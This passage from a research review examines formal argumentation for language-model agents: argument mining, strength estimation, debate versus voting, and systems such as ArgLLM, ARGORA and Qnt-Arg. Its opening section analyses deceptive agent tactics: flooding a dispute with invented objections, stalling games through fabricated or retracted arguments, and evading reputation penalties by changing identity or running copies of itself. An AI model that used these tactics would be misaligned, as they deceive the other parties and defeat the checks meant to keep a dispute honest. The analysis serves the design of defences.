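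An agent can also win by inventing more objections than the others can refute. Under grounded semantics, one unanswered objection keeps Collect from being accepted. If honest robots have an independent 95% chance of refuting each invented objection, their chance of refuting all of a hundred is about 0.6%. Language models make this tactic easier because they can quickly write many plausible objections, and other models in a group may find some of the false ones persuasive.

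Inventing or retracting arguments can also keep a game from ending. The turn-based game must end because each player has finitely many arguments and can't take any back. But an agent that can invent arguments never has to run out, and if the rules allow retractions, a losing player can retract and replay the same arguments forever. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri suggest treating a retraction as a promise not to use the argument again. That would guarantee an end, but it would penalise an agent that withdrew a sound argument by mistake.

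### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to require evidence. Rahwan and Larson assume an outside verifier that can check whether an agent could have made an argument, and that removes any agent caught inventing one. The verifier needs access to evidence and every agent's trust, which may be hard to arrange among strangers. If it insisted on evidence for every argument, it would also exclude a robot that saw the fallen tree but took no photograph. Such checks also don't reveal arguments that agents hide. An auditor who could read every agent's knowledge base would find Repair, but the agents would lose their privacy.

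Limits on moves help against flooding. A rule that every move must change who is winning excludes pointless objections but still allows damaging false ones. Maher's ban on unnecessary arguments is stricter, but checking it is coNP-complete under grounded semantics. A cap of five arguments per agent is easy to check, but an agent can still post a hundred objections by using twenty copies of itself, and the cap may prevent an honest agent from making a complicated case.

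Penalties and reputations work only if agents keep the same identity. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri cite a result that the probability of catching a liar approaches 1 as the players meet in more games, but a liar can escape this by changing its name after each game. Identity checks would make that harder, but somebody would have to run them, and they would shut out honest agents that can't prove who they are.

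A deposit that agents forfeit when caught lying could deter them even if they never returned. Suppose a successful lie is worth 10 and the group catches one lie in five. A liar has a 20% chance of losing its deposit and an 80% chance of gaining 10, so the deposit has to exceed 40 to make lying unprofitable. Honest newcomers would have to put up the same amount to take part in a dispute worth only 10, and would lose it if the group wrongly judged them to be lying.

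## Can language models turn text into formal arguments?

Every method so far starts with arguments and attacks that somebody has already put into a formal language. People argue in ordinary sentences, and so do agents built on language models, so a program has to convert the text into a graph before it can apply any semantics. Computer scientists call this argument mining. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, divide it into four steps:

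1. Mark the stretches of text that contain arguments.
2. Classify each one, for example as a claim or a premise.
3. Decide which of them are related.
4. Decide whether each relation is an attack or a support.

Gradual semantics also need a base strength for every argument, and ASPIC+ needs the rules inside each argument and the preferences between them.

### One misread remark

Suppose robot A announces that the road is open, so it can collect the parcel today. Robot C replies that a tree has fallen across the road. Robot D adds, "Yes, just like the tree C saw there last week, which was a shadow." Most people would notice the sarcasm and take D to be casting doubt on C's report. A program that relies on the word "yes" may conclude that D agrees with C. If we call the three messages Collect, Blocked and Shadow, the possible readings of D's remark have these results:

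| Reading of D's remark | Attacks in the graph | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks Blocked | Shadow → Blocked, Blocked → Collect | {Shadow, Collect} |
| It supports Blocked | Blocked → Collect | {Shadow, Blocked} |
| It attacks Collect | Shadow → Collect, Blocked → Collect | {Shadow, Blocked} |

The support in the second row has no arrow because Dung's frameworks contain only attacks. In both wrong readings, A gives up a trip it could have made, even though the semantics is applied correctly. Misreading a relation also affects a gradual semantics. With DF-QuAD and base strengths of 0.5, mistaking the attack for a support lowers the strength of Collect from 0.375 to 0.125.

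### Claims, premises and relations

Much of the research uses a collection of 402 student essays in which annotators have marked 6,089 components. Each is a major claim (the essay's thesis), a claim or a premise. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification*, have language models debate the label of each component:

1. A manager model estimates how likely each label is.
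2. The system assigns the two likeliest labels at random to two debaters, which argue for them over two rounds.
3. A judge model reads the debate and chooses a label.

The usual score for a label is F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines how often the program is correct when it applies the label with how often it finds the cases where the label belongs. Macro F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

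On 80 test essays, the debate reached a macro F1 of 0.857. The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.849 when it worked alone with the same definitions, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.785 with a plain prompt. The debate therefore added little, and most of the gain over Flash came from a stronger model with better instructions. A model that other researchers had trained on the essays scored higher, at 0.895.

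Relations between components are much harder to label. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), Baba and Chudziak used the same design to label pairs of components from the same paragraph as "support", "attack" or "none". They also added confidence gating, which skips the debate when the manager's probability for its top label is above a threshold.

| Method | Macro F1 | F1 for attacks |
|---|---|---|
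| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain prompt | 0.549 | 0.340 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the judge's definitions | 0.578 | 0.412 |
| Debate on every pair | 0.561 | 0.378 |
| Debate only if confidence is 0.70 or less | 0.585 | 0.427 |
| RoBERTa-large, an older model trained on the essays | 0.522 | 0.167 |

Debating every pair corrected 249 labels but introduced 236 errors. When the manager was confident, it was usually right, and a debater could mislead the judge with a plausible case for the wrong label. With gating, the models debated only 14% of the pairs, correcting 84 labels and introducing 48 errors.

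Gating scored only slightly higher than a single strong model (0.585 against 0.578), and Baba and Chudziak didn't test whether the difference is statistically significant. They also chose the threshold by comparing results on the test pairs, which probably inflates the method's score.

The low scores for attacks are a bigger problem for formal argumentation, because attacks are the only relation Dung's semantics use. With an F1 of 0.427, the system misses or wrongly reports about 2.7 attacks for every one it correctly identifies. This figure is rough because the test set has only 42 attacks among 2,407 pairs. But errors would accumulate even in a much better system. With about 30 pairs per essay, a program that had a 95% chance of labelling each pair correctly, independently of the others, would get every relation in an essay right only about 21% of the time.

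Longer texts also seem harder. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, could reconstruct the graphs of debates after seeing three worked examples. Average F1 was 0.71 on online debates with about 13 arguments each. On the play *Twelve Angry Men*, it was 0.70 for an act with 11 arguments but 0.45 for one with 39. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

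### Which graph is correct?

All these scores depend on the annotators' graph being right. In an essay comparing dormitories with apartments, one component is "an apartment is more expensive". Baba and Chudziak's manager model classified it as a premise, since it looks like a factual observation. The judge labelled it a claim, because the rest of the paragraph discusses whether it is true. The judge's label fits the definitions better, but careful annotators could easily disagree about such a sentence.

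If they do, scoring a program against one person's labels counts a defensible reading as a mistake. The score also has a practical ceiling. If two trained annotators give the same label to 90% of pairs, a program that matches one of them 90% of the time may be doing as well as a person could. A score of 0.585 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do on the same pairs.

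One response is to record the annotators' disagreement in the graph. If some think D's remark about the shadow is sarcastic and others don't, we can mark the remark's attack on Blocked as uncertain, as in an incomplete framework. Collect is then possibly but not necessarily accepted, so A has a reason to ask D what the remark meant.

Another response is to compare what graphs imply. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) tests whether models can translate descriptions into ASPIC+ theories, and accepts any theory that behaves like the intended one. This avoids penalising harmless differences, such as whether C's message is one argument or two. But checking only the final verdict would be too lenient, because a program that overlooked both C's message and D's would also accept Collect, and could not work out what to do if D withdrew its remark.

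### Asking a model for strengths

The simplest way to get a base strength is to ask a language model for a number. *MArgE* (2025) points out that the original version of argumentative language models, an earlier claim-checking system, uses the same model to write the arguments and score them. Such scores call for caution because *ArgBench* (2026), which covers 46 tasks, found that assessing argument quality was the hardest of the five skills it tested.

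*ARGORA* (2026) has a model score each argument for relevance, evidence and logical soundness, then averages the scores. It excludes scores of exactly 0 and 1 because extreme values can make the final strengths insensitive to attacks and supports. Inflated scores are a separate problem because they leave little room to tell arguments apart.

Alfano and colleagues found this bunching in their own tests. When they prompted a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, for the strengths of seven arguments about a carbon tax, every answer was 0.8 or 0.9. Their framework adjusts the prompted number according to how predictable the argument's wording is. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each word, given the preceding text, and rescales these averages so that the least predictable argument in the debate gets 0 and the most predictable gets 1. If s is the prompted strength, m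 is the argument's rescaled value and M is the average of m over the debate, the new base strength is:

s × (1 + m − M), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The seven strengths then ranged from 0.40 to 1. Across ten debates the researchers wrote for the purpose, the standard deviation rose from 0.11 to 0.25. Alfano and colleagues call the new distribution more meaningful, but they didn't compare the strengths with human ratings or with the truth of the arguments, so the wider spread may not be more accurate. A cliché is much more predictable than a report of something unexpected, such as a fallen tree.

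The rescaling can also exaggerate tiny differences. In a debate with only two arguments, one always gets 0 and the other 1, however similar they are. If both had a prompted strength of 0.6, their base strengths would become 0.3 and 0.9.

The framework treats relations in a similar way. The strength of an attack is the model's probability for "attack" minus its combined probability for "support" and "unrelated", so probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an attack of strength 0.6. With this method, speakers attacked their own arguments in 7% of attacks, compared with 18% with plain prompting, which is some evidence of better extraction. However, it found a relation in about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with a third of pairs in the student essays. Debates may be more tightly connected than essays, but without human labels we can't tell how many of these relations are real.

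After a gradual semantics has updated the strengths, the framework stores them in a fuzzy description logic. A description logic represents categories and the relations between things, and "fuzzy" means that a statement can hold to a degree between 0 and 1. Users can add background knowledge, such as that no party is both left-wing and right-wing, and then query the framework. In one example, the query is for climate arguments from left-wing parties that are under attack from right-wing ones. The framework returns the claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions, with a degree of 0.703.

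That degree seems to be a mistake. An answer's degree should be the lowest among the statements it depends on, and this answer depends on an attack of strength 0.5. The value 0.703 is the claim's own final strength under quadratic energy. These degrees would mislead a user who reads them as confidence in the whole answer.

### Are the numbers calibrated?

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain. To test a model's base strengths this way, researchers would first have to decide what a strength of 0.8 should predict, such as that the argument's premises are true. They have not agreed on an answer, and Prakken makes a similar complaint about gradual semantics.

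There is also little evidence that any such prediction would hold. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system in which each agent scores its own arguments, and acknowledges that the scores in its example don't come from calibration or a rating study. The gating experiment tested this indirectly, and the manager's confidence did help identify the pairs worth debating. But the confidences were coarse. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 increased the share of pairs debated from 14% to 48%, because about a third of the pairs had confidences in that range.

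Training may be more promising than prompting. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains a model to assign base strengths, using the final strength of the whole claim as feedback. This ties the base strengths to results that researchers can check, but it doesn't guarantee that each one is right, because many combinations lead to the same final verdict.

### Writing rules and preferences

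In LLM-ASPIC+, a system by Fang and colleagues, a language model extracts rules and preferences from text, and an ASPIC+ solver builds the arguments, resolves the conflicts and computes the grounded extension. The solver includes every attack and handles long chains correctly, so any errors must come from the extraction.

Those errors can still be serious. A model might read "if C reports a tree, the road is blocked" as a strict rule. D's remark about the shadow could then no longer undercut that step, because undercutting works only against defeasible rules. Speakers rarely say which kind of rule they mean, so the model has to guess from context.

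Other systems also leave the reasoning to a solver. Galitsky translates a language model's explanation into Defeasible Logic Programming to check whether the model's conclusion follows, for example whether a diagnosis is compatible with a patient's lab results. In a system for legal cases, De Angelis (2025) uses a neural network only to extract the facts, and a separate program learns the rules from examples of decided cases. This means a language model doesn't have to write the rules, but the system needs suitable examples.

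Language models can translate text into rules almost perfectly if the text is simple enough. In *ArgGYM*, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced a theory with the right behaviour for 99.2% of descriptions. These descriptions use controlled language, which excludes sarcasm and unstated premises.

Choosing preferences can be harder. In one task from Deveci and colleagues' benchmark, models must add preferences that give certain claims a requested status. When the theory compared arguments by their weakest link, which required a preference between premises, no model succeeded more than 26.7% of the time.

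### Computing the verdict without a solver

A model could also try to work out the accepted arguments itself. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) studied this separately from extraction by giving models finished graphs and asking for the extensions. They trained models on examples that explained the algorithms in detail and compared them with models that were only prompted to reason step by step.

*ArgGYM* is a harder and more recent test, in which models have to build the arguments from rules before they can evaluate them. It has 1,440 problems across 12 tasks, and an ASPIC+ program checks the answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% of the problems overall, the best result among 18 models. Its scores varied widely between tasks:

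| Task | Completely correct |
|---|---|
| Say whether claims are accepted under a named semantics | 98.3% |
| Predict which claims change status after an update | 86.7% |
| Give the status of several claims under grounded semantics | 61.7% |
| Find where the support for a claim fails, and what defeats it | 57.5% |

The third score is low partly because one wrong status makes the whole answer wrong. With partial credit, the model scored 97%. Across models, errors on this task were more common when a claim needed a long derivation or its correct status was "undecided". Deveci and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, so these scores may understate what the best current models can do.

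Training on such problems helps more on some tasks than others. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 20.4% to 53.3% on new problems. Its success rate rose from 24% to 80% on tasks that involve changing a theory, such as adding an attack that defeats a given claim, but only from 16% to 27% on tasks that involve analysing a theory.

An agent that already has the graph has little reason to use a language model here, because an ordinary program can compute the grounded extension quickly and exactly. The ability matters more when a model judges a debate directly from the text. Sanayei and colleagues tested this by having models rank the arguments in a debate and comparing the results with rankings that QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, computed from the graph. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average correlation was 0.11 with a plain prompt.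 With worked examples, it rose to 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play.

The models also relied on the order of the messages. When Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the arguments without changing the graph, Llama 3 70B's correlation on the play fell from 0.35 to 0.17, even with worked examples. A low correlation doesn't show whether a model misread the relations or weighed them badly. It may not reflect a mistake, because they gave every argument a base strength of 0.5 when they computed the QuAD rankings. A model that ranked a well-supported observation above a wild guess would score lower if the two had the same place in the graph.

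## Does formal argumentation improve decisions by language models?

Extracting a graph from text takes time and introduces errors, so it is worth doing only if it leads to better decisions than simpler methods. One simple method is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Another is free-text debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Free-text debate has no formal semantics to determine which arguments are accepted.

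*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate. Of the 97 designs with a defined way of settling on an answer, 46% used a majority vote, 21% continued until the agents agreed, and 13% used a judge to evaluate the arguments. Because so many debates end in a vote, a good result could come from the debate, the vote or both.

### Debate or voting?

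*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of debate from that of majority voting. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic and formal logic to medicine and common sense. The researchers recorded the majority answer before any debate, then let the copies debate for two, three or five rounds and recorded it again.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
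|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Extra rounds of debate usually lowered accuracy. On arithmetic, a vote among copies of Qwen was right 99% of the time before debate. After five rounds in which every copy saw all the answers, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a single copy working alone. Debate did help on some subjects. On medical questions, copies with different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, reached 84% with debate and 82% with a vote. Both models are small and date from 2024, but a larger Qwen model also gained nothing from debate on school mathematics (94.0%, against 94.3% for a vote).

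Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple mathematical model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each time that answer appears among the answers it can see, including its own.

Suppose three identical agents start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, 1.8 of their three answers will be right. After one round, in which each agent adds the three answers to its weights, its expected chance of being right is (3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3) = 0.6, the same as before. In a particular debate it could rise to 0.75, if all three happened to be right, or fall to 0.375, if all three were wrong. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called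 a martingale. The theorem requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it hears from, which is true here because the agents are identical and all hear one another.

The theorem is about each agent's belief, so the accuracy of the group's vote can still change. In this example, the vote is right 64.8% of the time before the debate and 64.2% after one round. Its accuracy falls slightly because agents that have heard the same answers tend to make the same mistakes.

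The agents in this model count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a proof has no more influence than a guess. The theorem therefore can't show that exchanging reasons is useless. Experiments are needed to find out whether real language models respond to good reasons. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual copies stayed about the same from round to round.

Other researchers have changed the assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents also report their confidence and tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar result for models trained to criticise the answers they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which a debate that starts with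 at least one response that fits the truth well can, under certain conditions, beat a vote. The benefit of debate also depends on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate compared with voting, while the newer Qwen3-4B showed a lasting gain under the same protocol.

The evidence agents have may matter as much as how they communicate. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) argues that forecasting agents herd when they all have the same evidence, and proposes giving each agent some evidence of its own.

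Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debates towards correct answers. Making agents keep any correct answer they gave raised average accuracy to about 83%, but this requires knowing the correct answers in advance. Two practical substitutes, which nudged agents towards the previous round's majority, improved on ordinary debate. They reached only about 76%, just below a plain vote, so voting is the baseline that a formal method has to beat.

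### Who writes the arguments, and who scores them?

ArgLLM, the system in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, uses one language model to judge whether a claim is true:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a two-level version, it then does the same for each of those arguments, which gives seven nodes including the claim.
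2. The same model rates how compelling each argument is, from 0% to 100%. These ratings become base strengths. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
3. A program applies DF-QuAD and labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5.

In the one-level version with a neutral start, the claim is judged true exactly when its supporter has a higher rating than its attacker. Quadratic energy, or any other semantics that treats attack and support symmetrically, would give the same result, so the formal computation does no more than compare two numbers.

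The developers tested four versions of ArgLLM on claims about common misconceptions, general reasoning and medicine. On the medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when it answered directly. ArgLLM reached 74% to 76% with a neutral start and 80% to 83% when it started from the model's own confidence. At least one version of ArgLLM beat every baseline in only six of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. The model's direct opinion of a claim seems to contain useful information that its arguments don't capture. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* describes a trained successor that uses only one level of arguments but allows any number of supporters and attackers.

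*ARGORA* covers questions with several possible answers. Several "expert" models each propose an answer and add arguments for and against. An orchestrator model scores the arguments, and a program discards near-duplicates. Each answer is the root of its own tree of arguments, and the answer with the highest final strength wins. The orchestrator also judges the answers from a condensed transcript, without seeing the trees. If it prefers a different answer, and its confidence in that answer is higher than the confidence computed from the trees for the winner, the program looks for one attack or support whose removal would make the orchestrator's choice win, and may switch to that answer.

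ARGORA, using three GPT-4o mini experts and DF-QuAD, beat majority voting on five of seven benchmarks. It scored 88.2% on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 82.4% for the better of two voting baselines. It was slightly behind on medical questions (81.6% against 82.2%) and graduate-level science (45.5% against 45.9%).

The voting baseline was weak, however. It took three answers at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next word, so the answers would mostly have been the same. Voting corrects mistakes only when the answers differ. On one benchmark, voting on direct answers scored the same as a single answer (60.4%). ARGORA also made many more calls to the model, because the experts wrote further arguments and the orchestrator scored each one.

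The developers also gave ARGORA a fabricated report of a ransomware attack that contained four inconsistencies. Three small Qwen models working together found all four and identified the report as fabricated. One such model working alone, and two larger models, classified it as real. This is a single case, and the developers didn't include a genuine report, so it doesn't show how often a system that looks for objections would reject a genuine one.

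Forecasting is another natural use, because it often requires combining evidence for and against a future event. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) describes a system in which people or programs debate one proposed change to a forecast at a time and vote on the arguments. The system blocks any new forecast that is irrational given the forecaster's own arguments and votes. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, by Gorur, Rago and Toni, extends the idea to language models that retrieve evidence. Each agent builds a quantitative bipolar framework for the claim, and the system combines the frameworks.

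Combining arguments from different agents could double-count evidence. If two agents each turn the same news story into an argument of strength 0.6, DF-QuAD gives the pair a combined strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. To avoid this, a system has to recognise when two arguments have the same source, which is harder than recognising similar wording.

### Predicting who won a debate

In November 2026, Han and colleagues compared several of these approaches on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about existing debates. The questions came from six collections and included whether a reply changed someone's mind in an online forum, whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case, and whether Wikipedia editors decided to delete an article. The researchers removed explicit statements of the outcome.

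Their own method, Qnt-Arg, builds its graph around the debate's participants. For each speaker, a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) writes an argument from that speaker's perspective and, in the two-level version, one supporting and one attacking argument aimed at the first-level arguments. The model rates each argument and, separately, how well it bears on its target. The claim's starting strength, or prior, comes from Perplexity Decider, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of text. DF-QuAD then computes the claim's final strength.

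| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model answers directly | 74.38% |
| Language model reasons step by step | 75.62% |
| Majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Decision model answers directly | 76.99% |
| ArgLLM, one level | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, two levels | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, one level | 78.32% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels | 78.41% |
| … with a neutral prior of 0.5 | 74.75% |
| … with one combined rating per argument | 76.72% |
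| … with both changes | 72.37% |
| Language model reads Qnt-Arg's graph and decides | 75.07% |
| Language model reads only the arguments and decides | 73.92% |

Qnt-Arg had the best overall result, but much of its accuracy came from the decision model. With a neutral prior, it was only slightly better than a direct answer and worse than a vote. With a prior from the language model instead of the decision model, its accuracy was 75.30%, also below the vote.

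The row with both changes is the fairest comparison with ArgLLM, because there Qnt-Arg uses the same neutral prior and the same kind of rating. Qnt-Arg still does almost eight percentage points better, so basing the arguments on the actual speakers helps. ArgLLM asks a model for one argument on each side, which may make a one-sided debate look balanced.

Qnt-Arg's 1.42-point lead over the decision model amounts to 31 more correct answers. The results for the individual collections imply that 22 of the 31 came from the Supreme Court cases, where a plain vote scored higher than Qnt-Arg (83.6% against 81.0%). On the Wikipedia discussions, the decision model and Qnt-Arg both scored 97.8%.

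The arguments helped mainly when the decision model was unsure. When it gave one answer a probability of at least 80%, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 of its errors but introduced 33 new ones. Similarly, Baba and Chudziak found that debate helped in argument mining only if the system skipped cases where the model was already confident.

A language model given the same graph, ratings and prior scored 3.3 points lower than DF-QuAD, which suggests that computing the strengths with a program helps. But the model also scored lower than the prior alone, which would have reached 76.99%, so it may have weighed the arguments reasonably but given the prior too little weight. Han and colleagues also ran the model without extended reasoning, and a model that used it might close the gap.

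These tasks measure how well a system predicts an outcome, which often differs from what is true. In one task, the system had to predict which side of a debate on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport gained more support from the audience. The decision model gave the side in favour a 38.5% chance. Qnt-Arg raised this to 52.6%, correctly predicting that side's win, partly because of two arguments that the other side's emotional anecdotes might not win over undecided voters. In Prakken's terms, that is a judgement about rhetorical strength, and a system that is good at such judgements could be poor at deciding whether the drugs should be allowed.

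### Checking claims against evidence

Han and colleagues also tested fact-checking. ArgRAG retrieves passages and builds a graph of the supports and attacks among the passages and the claim. Every node starts with a strength of 0.5, and ArgRAG uses quadratic energy to compute the claim's final strength. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) describes ArgRAG as needing no training.

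In Han and colleagues' alternative, Qlt-Arg, described earlier, more credible evidence attacks less credible evidence. The language model that makes the final decision is given the passages, their credibility scores, and which passages grounded semantics accepts. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. According to a news headline, it had, but the article underneath attributed the tear to vomiting. Given the passages alone, the model answered yes. Qlt-Arg scored the article's text as more credible than its headline (0.62 against 0.40), and with this system the model correctly answered no.

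The table shows accuracy on three datasets when each system used ten passages per claim.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no evidence | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| Language model with evidence | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Decision model with evidence | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Qlt-Arg on every claim | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
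| Qlt-Arg only if the semantics excludes a passage | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| *Share of claims where it excludes nothing* | *73.1%* | *81.9%* | *93.5%* |

On all three datasets, ArgRAG did worse than a language model given no evidence. One possible reason is that ArgRAG gives every passage the same starting strength, but with model-estimated strengths and weights it still did worse on two of the three.

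For most claims, grounded semantics accepted every passage, so its output couldn't help the language model distinguish between them. Han and colleagues therefore tried using Qlt-Arg only when the semantics excluded a passage, and otherwise had the language model read the evidence unaided. This selective version beat the unaided model by 0.2 to 3.1 points on all three datasets, including when each system used only five passages. It didn't consistently beat the decision model, which scored two points higher on DeepFact-Bench with ten passages.

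Another test on CONFACT removed parts of the information Qlt-Arg gives the language model. With neither credibility scores nor the list of accepted passages, accuracy was 78.2%. The scores alone gave 78.5%, the list alone 76.7%, and both together 80.3%. The list lowered accuracy when used alone and raised it only when combined with the scores. A model told only that a passage is "out" may discard useful evidence, whereas the scores show how close the competing passages were.

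### Questions without an agreed answer

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, accept that debate often fails to beat voting on questions with known answers. They argue that its real value is for questions such as whether free will exists, where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Their system, CHAL, gives each agent a philosophical outlook and a structured belief, made up of a thesis, the claims that support it, and the evidence, assumptions and definitions behind those claims. In CHAL, no claim can be stronger than the weakest element it depends on.

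In each round, the agents challenge one another's beliefs and reply. An adjudicator model scores both sides under a chosen system of logic, a chosen system of ethics or a mixture. An agent that loses an exchange has to weaken part of its belief, and one that wins gets a boost. The agents try to maximise the strength of their thesis. If it has n claims with an average strength of s, then by default:

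thesis strength = s × n / (n + 1)

The formula is equivalent to adding up the claims' strengths and dividing by n + 1, where n is the number of claims. A thesis with a single claim therefore can't exceed 0.5, even if that claim is a conclusive proof. Many moderate claims can also outrank a few strong ones, since two claims of 0.9 give 0.6 and nine claims of 0.7 give 0.63. A new claim raises the thesis's strength whenever it is stronger than the thesis's current strength. An agent with one claim of 0.9 could raise its thesis from 0.45 to 0.81 by stating that claim in nine different ways.

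The formula rewards the repetition, although other agents might challenge it. CHAL also shows each agent how much it would gain by adding a claim. The result is hard to interpret as a probability, although Giovannelli and Kent describe the strengths of individual claims in those terms. If a thesis needed all nine of its claims to be true, and each had an independent 90% chance, the thesis would have a 39% chance of being true, but the formula would give 0.81.

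OpenAI's o4-mini played every role in the experiments. In the main one, an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debated free will ten times under each of three adjudicators. The Empiricist did better when the adjudicator judged by logic, or by logic and ethics together, while the Supernaturalist did better under duty-based ethics alone, despite presenting similar arguments. In another experiment, each agent's final beliefs varied less across repeated debates when a third agent was added. Giovannelli and Kent see this as refinement, but herding could produce the same pattern.

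The experiments show that the choice of values largely determines who wins, which is useful to know if a system's designers would otherwise leave those values implicit. The experiments don't show that the agents ended up with better-supported beliefs. That would be difficult to test, because CHAL is suited to questions that have no known correct answers.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Rashomon Memory*, take a different approach and let the system report that it can't decide. Their example is a company that gave a client a 15% discount. Three agents, responsible for the client relationship, risk and finance, keep separate records of the same events. When someone asks a question, each agent proposes an answer and may attack the others' answers as misleading. A program then computes the grounded extension:

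| Question | Attacks | Accepted | What the system reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | all three | a combined answer |
| Should the client's subsidiary get similar terms? | 2 | risk, finance | a combined answer from those two |
| What is our current risk exposure? | 3 | risk | the risk agent's answer |
| How should we prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | none | the disagreement |

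On the last question, each agent attacked the other two. The relationship agent prioritized repairing the partnership, the risk agent prioritized fixing breaches of company policy, and the finance agent prioritized recovering lost profit. The system presented all three views and explained that the choice depended on the team's priorities. A vote would have ended in a three-way tie, and asking a model for one answer might have hidden the conflict.

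However, Sadowski and Chudziak's rule for reporting disagreement can miss an open dispute. Suppose the relationship and finance agents attack each other, and the risk agent neither attacks nor is attacked. The grounded extension then contains only the risk agent's answer, so the system would report that answer as the winner even though the other two agents' dispute is unresolved. Checking for answers labelled "undecided" would fix this. The researchers tested only four questions, did not compare the system with any alternative, and do not claim that it improves decisions.

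### Are these systems easier to understand and correct?

Even if accuracy is about the same, people may prefer a system whose reasoning they can inspect. A language model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. In ArgLLM, a fixed calculation produces the answer from the graph, so the graph accurately shows how the arguments' ratings led to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model rated one argument at 0.85 and another at 0.70.

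Using the model's own confidence as the starting score makes this problem worse, because the model gives no reasons for that confidence. This option was more accurate for most models in the ArgLLM tests, and Qnt-Arg also depended on its prior. But if a claim starts at 0.9 under DF-QuAD, the verdict changes only when the attackers outweigh the supporters by more than 0.44. A user could reject every supporting argument and still get the same answer.

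A program can find which argument in ARGORA's graph mattered most by removing each one and recalculating. But when the orchestrator overrules the graph, the program picks an argument whose removal makes the graph produce the orchestrator's answer. The edited graph then justifies a decision that the orchestrator made without it.

Users can also contest an answer by changing the graph. In one ArgLLM example, an attacking argument used fallacious reasoning, and lowering its strength from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict. The ArgLLM paper proves that, under DF-QuAD, strengthening or adding an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, though it may have no effect because DF-QuAD saturates.

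*ArgLLM-App* (2026) provides an interface for such corrections, where users can inspect the graph and add their own arguments. A correction to one graph normally affects only that case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) aims to make corrections carry over to other cases, using trees of arguments for each decision option. According to Han and colleagues, that system builds reusable graphs from policy documents.

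These guarantees all concern the calculation, and there is little evidence on whether people understand the graphs, find the real errors in them and make better decisions. ArgLLM's developers planned to evaluate it with people, ARGORA's developers left that to future work, and Sadowski and Chudziak ran no user studies. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Rago, Pálfi and colleagues of how the content and format of explanations affect comprehension and trust in healthcare. Trust alone would be a poor measure of success, because a convincing graph could also make people trust a wrong answer. A graph that displays refuted objections might also make people doubt a right answer, since confidence recovered only partly in the reinstatement experiment by Rahwan and colleagues. A better test would give people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with or without the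 graph, and count how many of each they changed.
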